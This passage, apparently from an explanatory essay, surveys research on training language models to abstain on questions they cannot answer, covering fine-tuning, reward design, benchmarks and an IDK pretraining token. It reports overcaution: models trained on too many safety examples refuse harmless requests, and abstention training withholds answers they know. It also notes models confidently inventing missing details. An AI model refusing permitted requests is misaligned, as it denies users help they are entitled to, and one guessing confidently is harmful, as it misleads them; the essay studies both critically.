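Developers use much the same methods to teach models to refuse harmful requests. They collect requests, write refusals as the targets, and fine-tune. These targets are easier to write than those for abstention because whether a model should refuse depends only on the request, while whether it should abstain on a factual question also depends on what it has learned. A request for help with making a poison is harmful whichever model receives it, so a person can write the refusal without testing the model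 first, and developers can use the same example for the next model.

Questions that nobody can answer are like harmful requests in that the same label is correct for every model. This may partly explain why fine-tuning on examples of abstention makes models abstain so often on unanswerable questions. Zhang and colleagues tested pretrained LLaMA-type models on questions that contradicted common sense or contained made-up concepts. The models declined only 2% to 28% of the time, even though the prompt said they could. After R-Tuning they declined 87% to 99% of the time, compared with 1% to 35% after fine-tuning on ordinary answers. None of these experiments measured how often pretrained models refuse harmful requests, so they don't show whether refusal is also rare before post-training.

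Wen and colleagues describe work by Bianchi and colleagues in which adding a few safety examples to a fine-tuning set made harmful responses less common without reducing the model's general abilities. A plausible explanation is that pretraining had already taught the model to recognise harmful topics, so the examples only had to teach it to refuse. Abstention could work similarly if the model has a reliable signal of its own ignorance. If the signal is weak, the model may learn to abstain by topic instead. For example, if most of the questions labelled "I don't know" are about birthdays, it can lower its loss by abstaining on all birthday questions, including those about Einstein's.

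The two behaviours also respond to different instructions. When Suresh and colleagues told their original models to decline if an image lacked the necessary evidence, abstention rose by 19 to 45 percentage points. An instruction to refuse harmful requests, which was irrelevant to these questions, changed the rate by between −2 and +13 points. Even with that instruction, the models almost never gave safety as their reason for abstaining.

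### When models decline too often

Both kinds of training can go too far. Bianchi and colleagues found that too many safety examples made models overly defensive. Such a model may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because the request contains the word "kill".

Luo and colleagues found a similar drawback when they repeated their rewriting experiment with refusals. Rewriting the examples that most encouraged refusal raised OLMo2-7B's score on one test of resistance to harmful requests from 79% to 88%, but lowered its score on XSTest, which is designed to detect excessive refusal, from 52% to 25%. They attribute the fall to needless refusals, but the XSTest score also fell to 25% when they rewrote the same examples as willing replies, so the fall can't reflect excessive refusal alone.

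With a strict cut-off, the training labels teach a model to abstain too often. Under Cheng and colleagues' rule, a model that correctly names the author of *Middlemarch* nine times out of ten still learns to withhold the name. Their main measure, the "truthful" rate, counts that abstention as correct, as it does for any question labelled "unknown". That label applied to 55% of the test questions, so a model that abstained on everything would score 55%, compared with 75% for the fine-tuned model. Cheng and colleagues found that stricter cut-offs raised the score, but part of that gain may come from counting such abstentions as correct.

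They also compared fine-tuning with instructing the original model to say "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer. The instructed model correctly answered 37% of all the test questions, and the fine-tuned model 29%. They then trained the fine-tuned model further with DPO, in which correct answers were preferred to abstentions on known questions, and abstentions to wrong answers on unknown ones. This raised the share of questions it answered correctly to 39%, but lowered the share on which it correctly abstained from 46% to 39%.

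Developers can reduce excessive refusal by fine-tuning on harmless requests that look dangerous, and they can use the same requests for many models. To reduce excessive abstention, they need questions that look obscure but that the model can answer, and they have to test each new model to find them.

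## What does rewarding abstention teach?

Developers who fine-tune a model on examples of abstention first have to find out what it knows, and the resulting labels can go out of date during training. Reinforcement learning avoids this step. The model replies to questions, a program scores the replies, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If an abstention scores higher than a wrong answer, the model can learn from its own successes and failures when to abstain.

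### When is a guess worth making?

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores t and an error scores 0. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering scores p on average, so the model should answer only if p > t.

A penalty for errors has the same effect. Subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t doesn't change which choice is better. A correct answer then scores 1, an abstention 0, and an error

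−t / (1 − t).

With t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. A model that is right 75% of the time gains an average of 0.75 points per question from right answers and loses 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 from wrong ones, so answering scores the same on average as abstaining.

Plain accuracy sets t to zero, so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Even a random date for Ilse Marrow's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* argues that this kind of scoring makes hallucination persist after pretraining, because developers choose models and methods by their scores. Of the ten influential benchmarks the paper examines, only one gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gives little.

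They also compared two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. By accuracy, o4-mini is better, but if each correct answer earned 1 point and each error lost 1, it would score −56 points per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −5.

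### Why training often starts with examples

The methods compared here use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model writes a group of replies to the same question. Each reply gets an advantage,

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation,

and training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a group has two replies about Marrow's birthday, a wrong date and "I don't know". If only accuracy counts, they get the same reward, so neither has an advantage. If the error gets −1 and the abstention 0, their advantages are −1 and +1.

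This works only if the model sometimes abstains. If it abstains once in 1,000 replies, a group of 16 contains an abstention 1.6% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁶). Most groups consist of 16 wrong dates with identical rewards, so the model learns nothing from them. If it abstains once in 20 replies, 56% of groups contain an abstention. A single abstention among 15 wrong dates gets an advantage of 3.9, so the model can learn quickly once abstentions appear. The rarity of abstention in training text could therefore still matter at this stage by keeping the starting rate low.

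Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* with Granite-3.3-2B, a small IBM model. Even when told to answer only if it was certain, the model abstained on 0.03% of competition mathematics problems. At that rate, only about one in 400 groups of eight replies would contain an abstention. After reinforcement learning with rewards of 1 for a right answer, −0.25 for abstaining and −1 for an error, the model never abstained. In another run, the researchers first fine-tuned the model with "I don't know" as the target for a random 30% of questions. After reinforcement learning, it abstained on 39% of the problems, even though they had lowered the reward for abstaining to −0.5.

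The examples solved the sampling problem but left the model worse than reinforcement learning alone had. With reinforcement learning alone, it gave 66% right answers and 34% wrong ones. With the examples added, it gave 35% right answers and 26% wrong ones, so it lost 31 points of right answers to avoid 8 points of wrong ones. It was also less accurate on the problems it did answer. Random labels can't teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer, and the rewards evidently didn't correct this. Jha and colleagues point out that the model gave half as many wrong answers as the original model, which got 54% wrong, while its right answers fell only from 46% to 35%. The trained models were tested on only around 100 questions, but these differences are large.

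Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, tested the two stages separately. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on answerable questions and on questions nobody can answer as asked, such as a problem that asks for x² + y without defining y. On an unanswerable question, abstaining earned 0.3 points and correctly explaining the problem earned another 0.7. On an answerable one, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1. (A correctly formatted reply earned an extra point.)

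| Training | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained and explained correctly | Right on answerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 0.6% | 48.8% | 18.8% |
| Examples only | 51.9% | 37.0% | 55.4% | 17.3% |
| Rewards only | 65.1% | 8.5% | 53.3% | 12.5% |
| Examples, then rewards | 68.1% | 55.1% | 57.2% | 20.4% |
| The same without unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 3.1% | 67.5% | 0.5% |

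These results fit the sampling argument. Rewards alone taught the model to abstain, and if the original model abstained at the same rate on every unanswerable question, 79% of groups of 16 would contain an abstention. Only 9% would contain a correct explanation, which the model needed examples to learn.

The last row suggests that learning to abstain left the model with fewer right answers than it could have had. Training with unanswerable questions raised right answers from 48.8% to 57.2%, but training without them brought right answers to 67.5%, about 10 points more. Liang and colleagues conclude from the rise to 57.2% that the model learned to abstain without sacrificing right answers.

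This reward would not stop a model from inventing Ilse Marrow's birthday. The question is answerable because her nephew knows the date, and the reward scores a wrong date higher than an abstention. The reward teaches a model to recognise faulty questions and to guess on all the others.

### What happens when abstaining beats being wrong?

For missing facts, the reward has to depend on whether the model's own answer is right. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on one set of factual questions and tested them on that set and three others. The table shows the averages when the models had no documents to consult. The last column is the share of responses that were neither right nor wrong.

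| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama | Examples (R-Tuning) | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Llama | Reward for accuracy only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama | TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen | None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen | Examples (R-Tuning) | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| Qwen | Reward for accuracy only | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
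| Qwen | TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

Llama and Qwen already abstained on about 15% of questions, so training could start from rewards alone. Rewarding only accuracy almost eliminated abstention. Compared with the accuracy-only reward, TruthRL lowered Llama's share of right answers by 5.7 points and its share of wrong answers by 42.8 points. For Qwen, right answers fell by 10.0 points and wrong answers by 57.7. Fine-tuning on examples left both models with far fewer right answers than TruthRL did.

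Such favourable exchanges are possible only if a model can identify fairly well which of its answers are likely to be wrong. They are good evidence that these two models had a usable signal of likely errors but were not using it. With documents to consult, Llama also abstained on 84.5% of a set of especially hard questions. The version trained for accuracy got nearly all the questions in that set wrong.

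TruthRL may work better than training on examples partly because its rewards adjust as the model changes. Wei and colleagues also tried giving 1 point for abstaining on any question that the original model had got wrong in all 256 attempts. This slightly lowered the overall score. They suggest that labels based on the original model became outdated as the model learned during training.

TruthRL gives a model 1 for a right answer, −1 for an error and 0 for abstaining, which teaches it to answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. More generally, an abstention reward of r sets this threshold at (1 + r)/2. Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and 0.5, which set the threshold at 25% and 75%, and concluded that 0 works best. But they judged the results by right answers minus wrong ones, which is the same scoring rule as a reward of 0. If their measure had also given half a point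 per abstention, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would have won, by 51.6 to 49.2.

Jha and colleagues varied the reward more widely on medical questions with four possible answers and an option to abstain. They used Granite and a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, without first showing them any examples of abstention.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
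|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0% |

A random choice among four answers is right 25% of the time, so abstaining gains nothing at the lowest reward, and neither model abstained there. Qwen then became more cautious with each increase in the reward. Compared with its results before training (65.4% right and 27.3% wrong), it lost about as many right answers as wrong ones at the highest reward. This trade-off is much worse than TruthRL's, but still worthwhile at a threshold of 65%. Multiple choice makes a better trade-off harder to achieve, because many of the guesses a model gives up would have been right by luck.

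Granite stopped answering altogether at the highest abstention reward, although 71% of the answers it gave at a reward of 0 were right. This may be the sampling problem in reverse. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are the same and there is no right answer to reinforce.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, object that TruthRL's fixed reward ignores how hard a question is. They estimate difficulty from p̂, the share of attempted answers in a group of replies that are right. After computing all the advantages as in TruthRL, they add 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention. In a group with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, this raises the advantage of abstaining from 0.71 to 1.37. If five answers are right and one is wrong instead, it lowers the advantage from −0.71 to −1.37.

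The adjustment leaves the threshold unchanged because the ordinary advantage and the added term both change sign when right and wrong answers are equally common. TIAR therefore mostly strengthens the incentives TruthRL already provides. Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 656 questions and tested them on AbstentionBench. For Llama, TIAR scored higher than TruthRL on a combined measure of abstention precision and recall on 17 of 31 datasets, and average accuracy was almost the same (72.6% compared with 72.7%). This is weak evidence of an improvement, since 17 of 31 is close to an even split and each result comes from a single training run.

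### Can a model follow a scoring rule in the prompt?

A wrong guess about what an acronym stands for usually does less harm than a wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry. Training with one fixed reward doesn't teach a model to treat these questions differently unless it can judge the stakes. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* therefore proposes stating the scoring rule in the question.

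In February 2026, the researchers tested this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They did not train the models. The prompt gave the credit for abstaining as 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9, equivalent to error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. In all but one case, the models abstained more when the credit was higher.

In a simple consistency check, the model answered twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, the reply was the first answer, and if not, it was "I don't know". When the stated penalty was zero, the model instead picked the better of its two answers.

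| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | With the check | Score, penalty of 1 stated | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

When the prompt stated no rule, the check removed many errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the same replies were scored afterwards with a penalty of 1, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. When the prompt stated the rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty.

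Without the check, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. Under the prompt's penalty of 3, answering was worthwhile only with more than a 75% chance of being right, but fewer than 75% of each model's answers were right. The models responded to the size of the penalty but overestimated how often they were right. Newer models may behave differently.

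*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* presents a reward that trains a model to estimate its chance of being right and to abstain when that chance falls below a threshold the user sets. Pan and colleagues describe the abstention reward as 2t − 1, where t is the stated threshold. A right answer gets 1 and an error gets −1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining exactly when the model's chance of being right exceeds t. But users rarely state a threshold, so a developer still has to choose a default or train the model to infer the stakes.

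### What a reward cannot supply

Giving a wrong date for Ilse Marrow's birthday a score of −1 requires knowing the correct date, or at least knowing that this one is wrong. The score is therefore a form of direct negative evidence, like the labelled errors that Karbasi and colleagues' detector needs. In TruthRL and TIAR, another language model provides this evidence by comparing each reply with a reference answer. Pan and colleagues warn that this judge's mistakes affect what the trained model learns.

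An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, replaced part of this evidence with agreement among the model's own answers. For each question, Llama3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B gave ten answers and marked each "sure" or "unsure". An and Xu counted "unsure" as abstaining. An answer marked "sure" earned a point if at least five of the ten answers shared its meaning, and one marked "unsure" earned a point if fewer than five did.

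Nobody needs to know the right answer to award these points, but the method failed when used alone. A model could collect them by giving different wrong answers each time and marking them all "unsure", and the trained Qwen model abstained on almost every question. An and Xu therefore added a reward for right answers, which again requires knowing them. Agreement can also mislead, because a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times earns the point for being "sure".

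With both rewards, Qwen scored 81 out of 100 on trivia questions, compared with 54 after R-Tuning. The score combines answering what the model knew with abstaining on the rest. Qwen's share of right answers barely changed, from 51.7% to 51.3%, while Llama's fell from 68.4% to 61.7%. Right answers fell more on questions people had typed into Google, from 27.6% to 20.4% for Qwen and from 37.1% to 21.7% for Llama.

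Even perfect scoring can't help a model separate questions it can't tell apart. Suppose a model has learned the birthdays of 60 out of 100 little-known people, but nothing in its internal activity distinguishes those 60 from the other 40. Its best estimate is then that each answer has a 60% chance of being right. No penalty for wrong answers will make it answer the 60 and abstain on the 40. With a penalty of 1, its best policy is to answer all 100 questions and get 40 wrong. With a penalty of 3, the best policy is to abstain on all of them and withhold the 60 birthdays it has learned.

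## Does learned abstention carry over to new kinds of question?

Suppose developers train a model to say "I don't know" to hundreds of questions about obscure people's birthdays, and it then says so when asked for Ilse Marrow's. It may have learned to give this reply to questions with this wording, to avoid the topic of birthdays, or to abstain whenever its internal signals show that it lacks the answer. More questions about obscure people's birthdays can't distinguish these possibilities, because the reply would be the same in each case. But if the model can't name the designer of Alaska's flag, we would expect it to abstain on that question only if it had learned the third rule.

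### What AbstentionBench found

Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench from 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions alongside answerable ones. The unanswerable ones have unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective answers, missing details or an unclear intent. To create some of the mathematics and science questions, they deleted everything before the final sentence of a problem, leaving only a question such as "How many pens does she have left?"

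One study tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama. A small Llama model classified each reply as an abstention or not, with 88% accuracy on a sample labelled by people. The main measure, recall, was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions about things nobody knows to nearly zero on medical cases with missing details. Good results on one kind of question are therefore weak evidence of good results on another.

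Average recall was almost the same for Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. A larger model has usually learned more facts, but those facts can't supply information missing from a question, such as how many pens an unnamed girl started with.

Training models to reason made abstention worse. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers usually train them on problems with a correct answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such models with the ordinary chat models they were built from, and found that abstention fell by an average of 24%. Even on mathematics problems, the reasoning models often invented details that the question left out. Their written reasoning expressed more doubt, but they still ended with a definite answer.

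These models are now old, but a more recent comparison found the same pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) tested open models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning versions abstained less reliably than both the chat versions and 83 people who judged whether similar questions were answerable. Within the first quarter of their reasoning, the models usually detected that information was missing, but they continued reasoning.

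Training that rewards only correct answers is a more likely cause than reasoning itself. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) found that models abstained better when they were asked to reason step by step and given strict instructions about abstaining. Tsvilodub and colleagues also raised abstention in reasoning models by rewarding it on unanswerable questions, but their test questions came from the same benchmarks as the training questions, so the improvement may not carry over to other kinds of question.

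### Do the models of late 2026 do better?

A search found no AbstentionBench results for the leading models of late 2026, but other tests cover them. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* consists of difficult factual questions that have answers, so it tests whether a model abstains when it doesn't know something. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported in November that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. Gemini 4 Carbon now scores 54, although the current version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

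Much of this progress may come from models answering more questions correctly. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead with a score of 40, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed the gain mainly to higher accuracy. It also found that accuracy rises strongly with model size among open models. A larger model can therefore give fewer wrong answers without becoming better at abstaining.

Models still differ widely in how often they answer wrongly, as two of the current leaders show. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its score is only 46, which implies that it answers about 22% of all questions wrongly, or roughly 70% of those it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon gives a wrong answer to only 11% of the questions it doesn't get right. Together with its score, this implies that it answers about 59% of all questions correctly and 5% wrongly.

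A low rate of wrong answers could come from general caution, so some researchers remove the correct answer and check whether the model abstains more often. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) did this with multiple-choice questions on Arctic science. With the correct answer available, eight ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models abstained on 0% to 63% of questions. After the researchers replaced it with a wrong answer, abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average, and the change was statistically significant for just two models. A model that didn't know the answer had the same reason to abstain both times, which could explain part of this result, but it can't explain why the models that almost never abstained still picked an option when every option was wrong.

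*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) also removed the correct answers from questions in six benchmarks. The best of the 11 models tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, still answered between 17% and 54% of the questions that had become unanswerable, depending on the benchmark. The Qwen models answered at least 90%.

### Being unsure and noticing a faulty question

A model trained to abstain when a problem lacks a necessary detail may still answer a question that has a false premise. Asked "A ferry sails at 20 miles an hour. How long does the crossing take?", the model correctly replies that it needs the distance. It is then asked, "The ferry from Madrid to Paris sails at 20 miles an hour and covers 650 miles. How long does the crossing take?" No such ferry exists, because both cities are far inland. But if the model has learned only to check for missing numbers, it answers 32.5 hours, since none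 are missing.

A rule based on confidence might fail here too, because dividing 650 by 20 is easy and the model may be highly confident in the result. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) examined whether a model's uncertainty about an answer and its ability to recognise that a question has no answer depend on different signals. The study used five chat models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and SelfAware, a set of questions, some of which have no definite answer. Wagner trained simple classifiers on either the probabilities of a model's answer or the model's internal activity just before answering. The table gives the classifiers' AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

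| Source of the signal | Right or wrong answer | Answerable or unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probabilities | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Internal activity | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

The models' probabilities predicted fairly well whether an answer was right, but barely predicted whether a question was answerable. Their internal activity carried information about both, but not as a single measure of doubt. Wagner trained a classifier to separate correctly answered questions from unanswerable ones. It grouped wrongly answered questions, which it had not seen in training, with the correctly answered ones, so the models evidently did not treat unanswerable questions as just very hard ones.

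The scores of 0.97 to 0.99 overstate what the models represent, because SelfAware's unanswerable questions are also worded differently from its answerable ones. A classifier based only on which words a question contained scored 0.87. Wagner therefore used CREPE, a set of real questions from a Reddit forum, some of which rest on a false assumption. Scores there were 0.59 using words alone, 0.50 to 0.58 using answer probabilities, and 0.69 to 0.73 using internal activity. Classifiers trained on internal activity for SelfAware scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, so part of the signal carried over to a quite different kind of question.

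The models made little use of this signal on their own. With an ordinary prompt, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters never explicitly challenged a false assumption. When Wagner instructed it to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of them but also wrongly corrected 57% of the sound questions. When Wagner used the internal classifier to choose which questions came with this instruction, the model challenged 42% of the false assumptions and wrongly corrected 14% of the sound questions.

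Larger models may show a similar split. Arena, a platform for comparing models, describes BullshitBench v2, a test with 100 questions built on nonsense, such as invented concepts in medicine or finance. Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models challenged the nonsense far more often than any other company's models. But Claude Fable 5.1 readily guesses on AA-Omniscience's factual questions. These are different versions of Claude, so the contrast is only suggestive, but a model that challenges faulty questions evidently won't always abstain when it doesn't know a fact.

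### What carries over from training?

The results for fine-tuning are mixed. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Fine-tuning on examples and then on preferences improved abstention on most kinds of question. But abstention got worse on questions with missing details, dropping sharply after the fine-tuning on examples. The researchers suggest that the training data contained too few such questions. If so, what the model learned about other kinds of unanswerable question didn't carry over to these.

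R-Tuning's results are more encouraging. It taught models to decline most questions that contradicted common sense or contained made-up concepts, even though its training questions all came with correct answers. Such questions often look odd, which may make them easier to catch than ordinary-looking questions with false assumptions. Liang and colleagues describe abstention learned from examples as often formulaic and easily disrupted by a change of wording or source.

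The most direct test of abstention learned through rewards comes from Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model only on mathematics problems, rewarding abstention more than a wrong answer but less than a right one. Each prompt specified how cautious the model should be. On a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The method also prevents the collapse into constant abstention that can occur with ordinary reinforcement learning.

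The researchers then gave the model 8,220 questions from AbstentionBench, on subjects from medicine to moral dilemmas. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.472 at a low level of caution to 0.677 at the highest. A chat model of the same size scored 0.590. Arora and colleagues call this a hint of generalisation.

It may be a weak one. About 44.7% of the questions were unanswerable, so a model that abstained on everything would have a precision of 0.447 and a recall of 1. Its F1 would be

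2 × 0.447 × 1 / (0.447 + 1) = 0.62.

Much of the rise could come from abstaining more often on every kind of question, though the comparison is only approximate because the reported scores are averages over datasets. But AbstentionBench counts abstaining on an answerable question as a mistake, even if the model can't solve it. The score may therefore undervalue a model that has learned to abstain on questions it can't solve, which is what the mathematics training rewarded.

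Some of the model's written reasoning suggests how it decides to abstain. In one problem about marbles, it found that two whole numbers had to multiply to 5/3, concluded that it had probably made a mistake, and abstained. It could apply the same check to a physics problem, but the check wouldn't help with a question about Ilse Marrow's birthday, which involves no calculation.

A general readiness to answer or abstain seems to carry over more easily than the ability to judge which questions to answer. In the last stage of Tülu 3's training, rewards for solving mathematics problems correctly and following instructions lowered abstention on AbstentionBench. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) found that even one example in the prompt can raise abstention. After 13 models saw an unanswerable question, they produced 272 new abstentions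 on answerable ones. Their earlier answers to those questions had scored nearly as high on average as their answers to the questions they still answered (0.70 compared with 0.75). In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), adding an "Unknown" option also sharply increased abstention, mostly on questions that the models answered correctly without it.

A search found no experiment that trained the same model by both methods and left the same kind of question out of training each time. There is some reason to expect abstention learned from rewards to carry over better. If every training problem has an answer and comes in the same format, as in Arora and colleagues' experiment, a model can use wording less to decide when to abstain, so it has to rely more on signs that it is failing. But hard problems may also share topics, and a model could learn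 to abstain on those topics instead.

### What do unknown questions have in common?

Learners can extend a restriction to new words if something marks the words it covers. For example, the form of "ablim" marked it as a restricted word for the students who learned not to put such adjectives before a noun.

The wording of a question usually doesn't show that the model lacks the fact needed to answer it, since "When is Ilse Marrow's birthday?" has the same form as "When is Albert Einstein's birthday?" *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the related point that benchmarks sort unanswerable questions into the same types for every model, regardless of why a particular model can't answer.

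For missing facts, then, the shared property must be something in the model's own activity. It could be how much its answers vary over many attempts, or the activation of features that respond to unfamiliar names. The question about the ferry from Madrid to Paris may produce neither signal, since both cities are familiar and the calculation gives the same result every time. That question instead conflicts with what the model has learned about geography. Training on one kind of question may therefore not teach a model to abstain on the other.

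Abstaining on unclear questions and abstaining on missing facts may still share a later step. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) looked inside two small models for patterns of activity that control both, as well as refusal of harmful requests. The patterns partly overlapped, which is unsurprising because all three behaviors produce similar replies. The overlap doesn't show that the models detect the three problems in the same way. The study did not test whether training on one behavior would carry over to the others.

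Some questions may carry no sign that a model should abstain. Suppose the only post about Marrow in a model's training text gives her birthday, wrongly, as 6 March. If the model has learned that date well, it may answer "6 March" in 50 out of 50 attempts, and its confidence would not distinguish this question from one it can answer correctly.

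## Could pretraining itself supply the missing evidence?

Fine-tuning and rewards can teach a model to act on its signals of ignorance, but they can't make it separate questions that produce the same internal activity. If those signals are too weak, developers could try to strengthen them in pretraining, where a model learns most of its facts. They could change the loss, add new kinds of text, or train on more than one answer to the same question. For each of these, it matters whether the added signal depends on what the model knows or only on what a writer knew.

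### A token for "I don't know"

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added a token called IDK to the vocabulary and changed the training target wherever the model's favourite next token was wrong. Part of the target, λ, moves from the token that occurred to IDK:

λ = Π × (1 − p(correct) / p(favourite)),

where Π caps the share and was one half in the main experiments. Suppose the text reads "The bridge collapsed in November", and before the last word the model gives "June" a probability of 0.40 and "November" 0.10. Then λ is 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375, and the loss is

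−0.625 log p(November) − 0.375 log p(IDK).

If the model had given "November" the highest probability, λ would be zero. The model would get the ordinary loss plus a penalty, −log(1 − p(IDK)), for any probability it gave to IDK.

This signal depends on the model, since one that already expected "November" would get no push towards IDK from the same sentence. It also doesn't require anyone to write abstentions or label questions.

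The researchers continued training Mistral 7B on a billion tokens of the Pile, then asked it to complete factual sentences. The shares below follow from the precision and recall they report.

| Test | Right / wrong before | Right / wrong / abstained after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 52.0 / 48.0% | 52.0 / 19.7 / 28.3% |
| PopQA | 35.5 / 64.5% | 20.5 / 5.7 / 73.8% |
| LAMA Google-RE | 48.1 / 51.9% | 40.6 / 16.5 / 42.9% |
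| LAMA T-REx | 71.2 / 28.8% | 65.5 / 8.5 / 26.0% |
| LAMA SQuAD | 45.8 / 54.2% | 44.3 / 17.2 / 38.5% |

Training on the same text with the ordinary loss changed little, so the gain came from the new loss. But much of that gain was possible without further training. When the researchers sampled several answers from the original model and abstained unless more than half agreed in meaning, an average of 73% of its answers were right, compared with 76% for the IDK model, and the two gave almost the same number of right answers. The pretrained model evidently already had most of the information needed to decide when to abstain, and the new token made it usable with less computation. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) likewise finds that the apparent advantage of abstention training comes largely from better answers rather than better decisions about when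 to abstain.

The method also has drawbacks. The two smallest models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, collapsed during training. Their initial probability for IDK was so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss enormous. When Mistral wrote summaries, the researchers had to ignore the IDK token because the model was likely to produce it somewhere in a long text.

A deeper problem is that the loss treats every wrong prediction as ignorance. After "She opened the", a model may favour "door" when the text continues with "window". The loss then moves part of the target to IDK, even though there is no fact to know. Cohen and colleagues suggest applying the loss only to names and other factual words. The formula can also miss real ignorance. If a model spread its probability evenly over the twelve months for a stranger's birthday, the month in the text would tie for the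 highest probability, so λ would be zero and IDK would get no share.

Later work still uses a special token. *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar loss called SEAL. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) argues that abstaining token by token makes models more cautious but less accurate. Its method fine-tunes the model on examples that place the token after a complete answer if the pretrained model got the question wrong in all five attempts. After this training, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters marked only 3.7% of its right answers to science questions as uncertain, and 78% of the answers it marked were wrong. Placing the token after the answer avoids the problem with "door" and "window", but developers again need questions with known answers.

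*Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (Cohen, Fahn and de Melo, 2025) reports that training with the IDK token also makes it easier to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model is right. The paper's detailed results don't clearly support this. After the training, a simple classifier using the best layer for each of 16 datasets was more accurate on seven and less accurate on nine, and its average accuracy fell from 68.9% to 67.3%.

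### What happens when text says a claim is false?

Adding more statements of "I don't know" to the corpus would mostly show the model what the writers didn't know, and hallucination can persist even when such statements are common. False claims labelled as false look more promising, because Gold's learner and the hallucination detector needed labelled errors, and because a false claim is false for every reader. But the model has to learn the label along with the claim.

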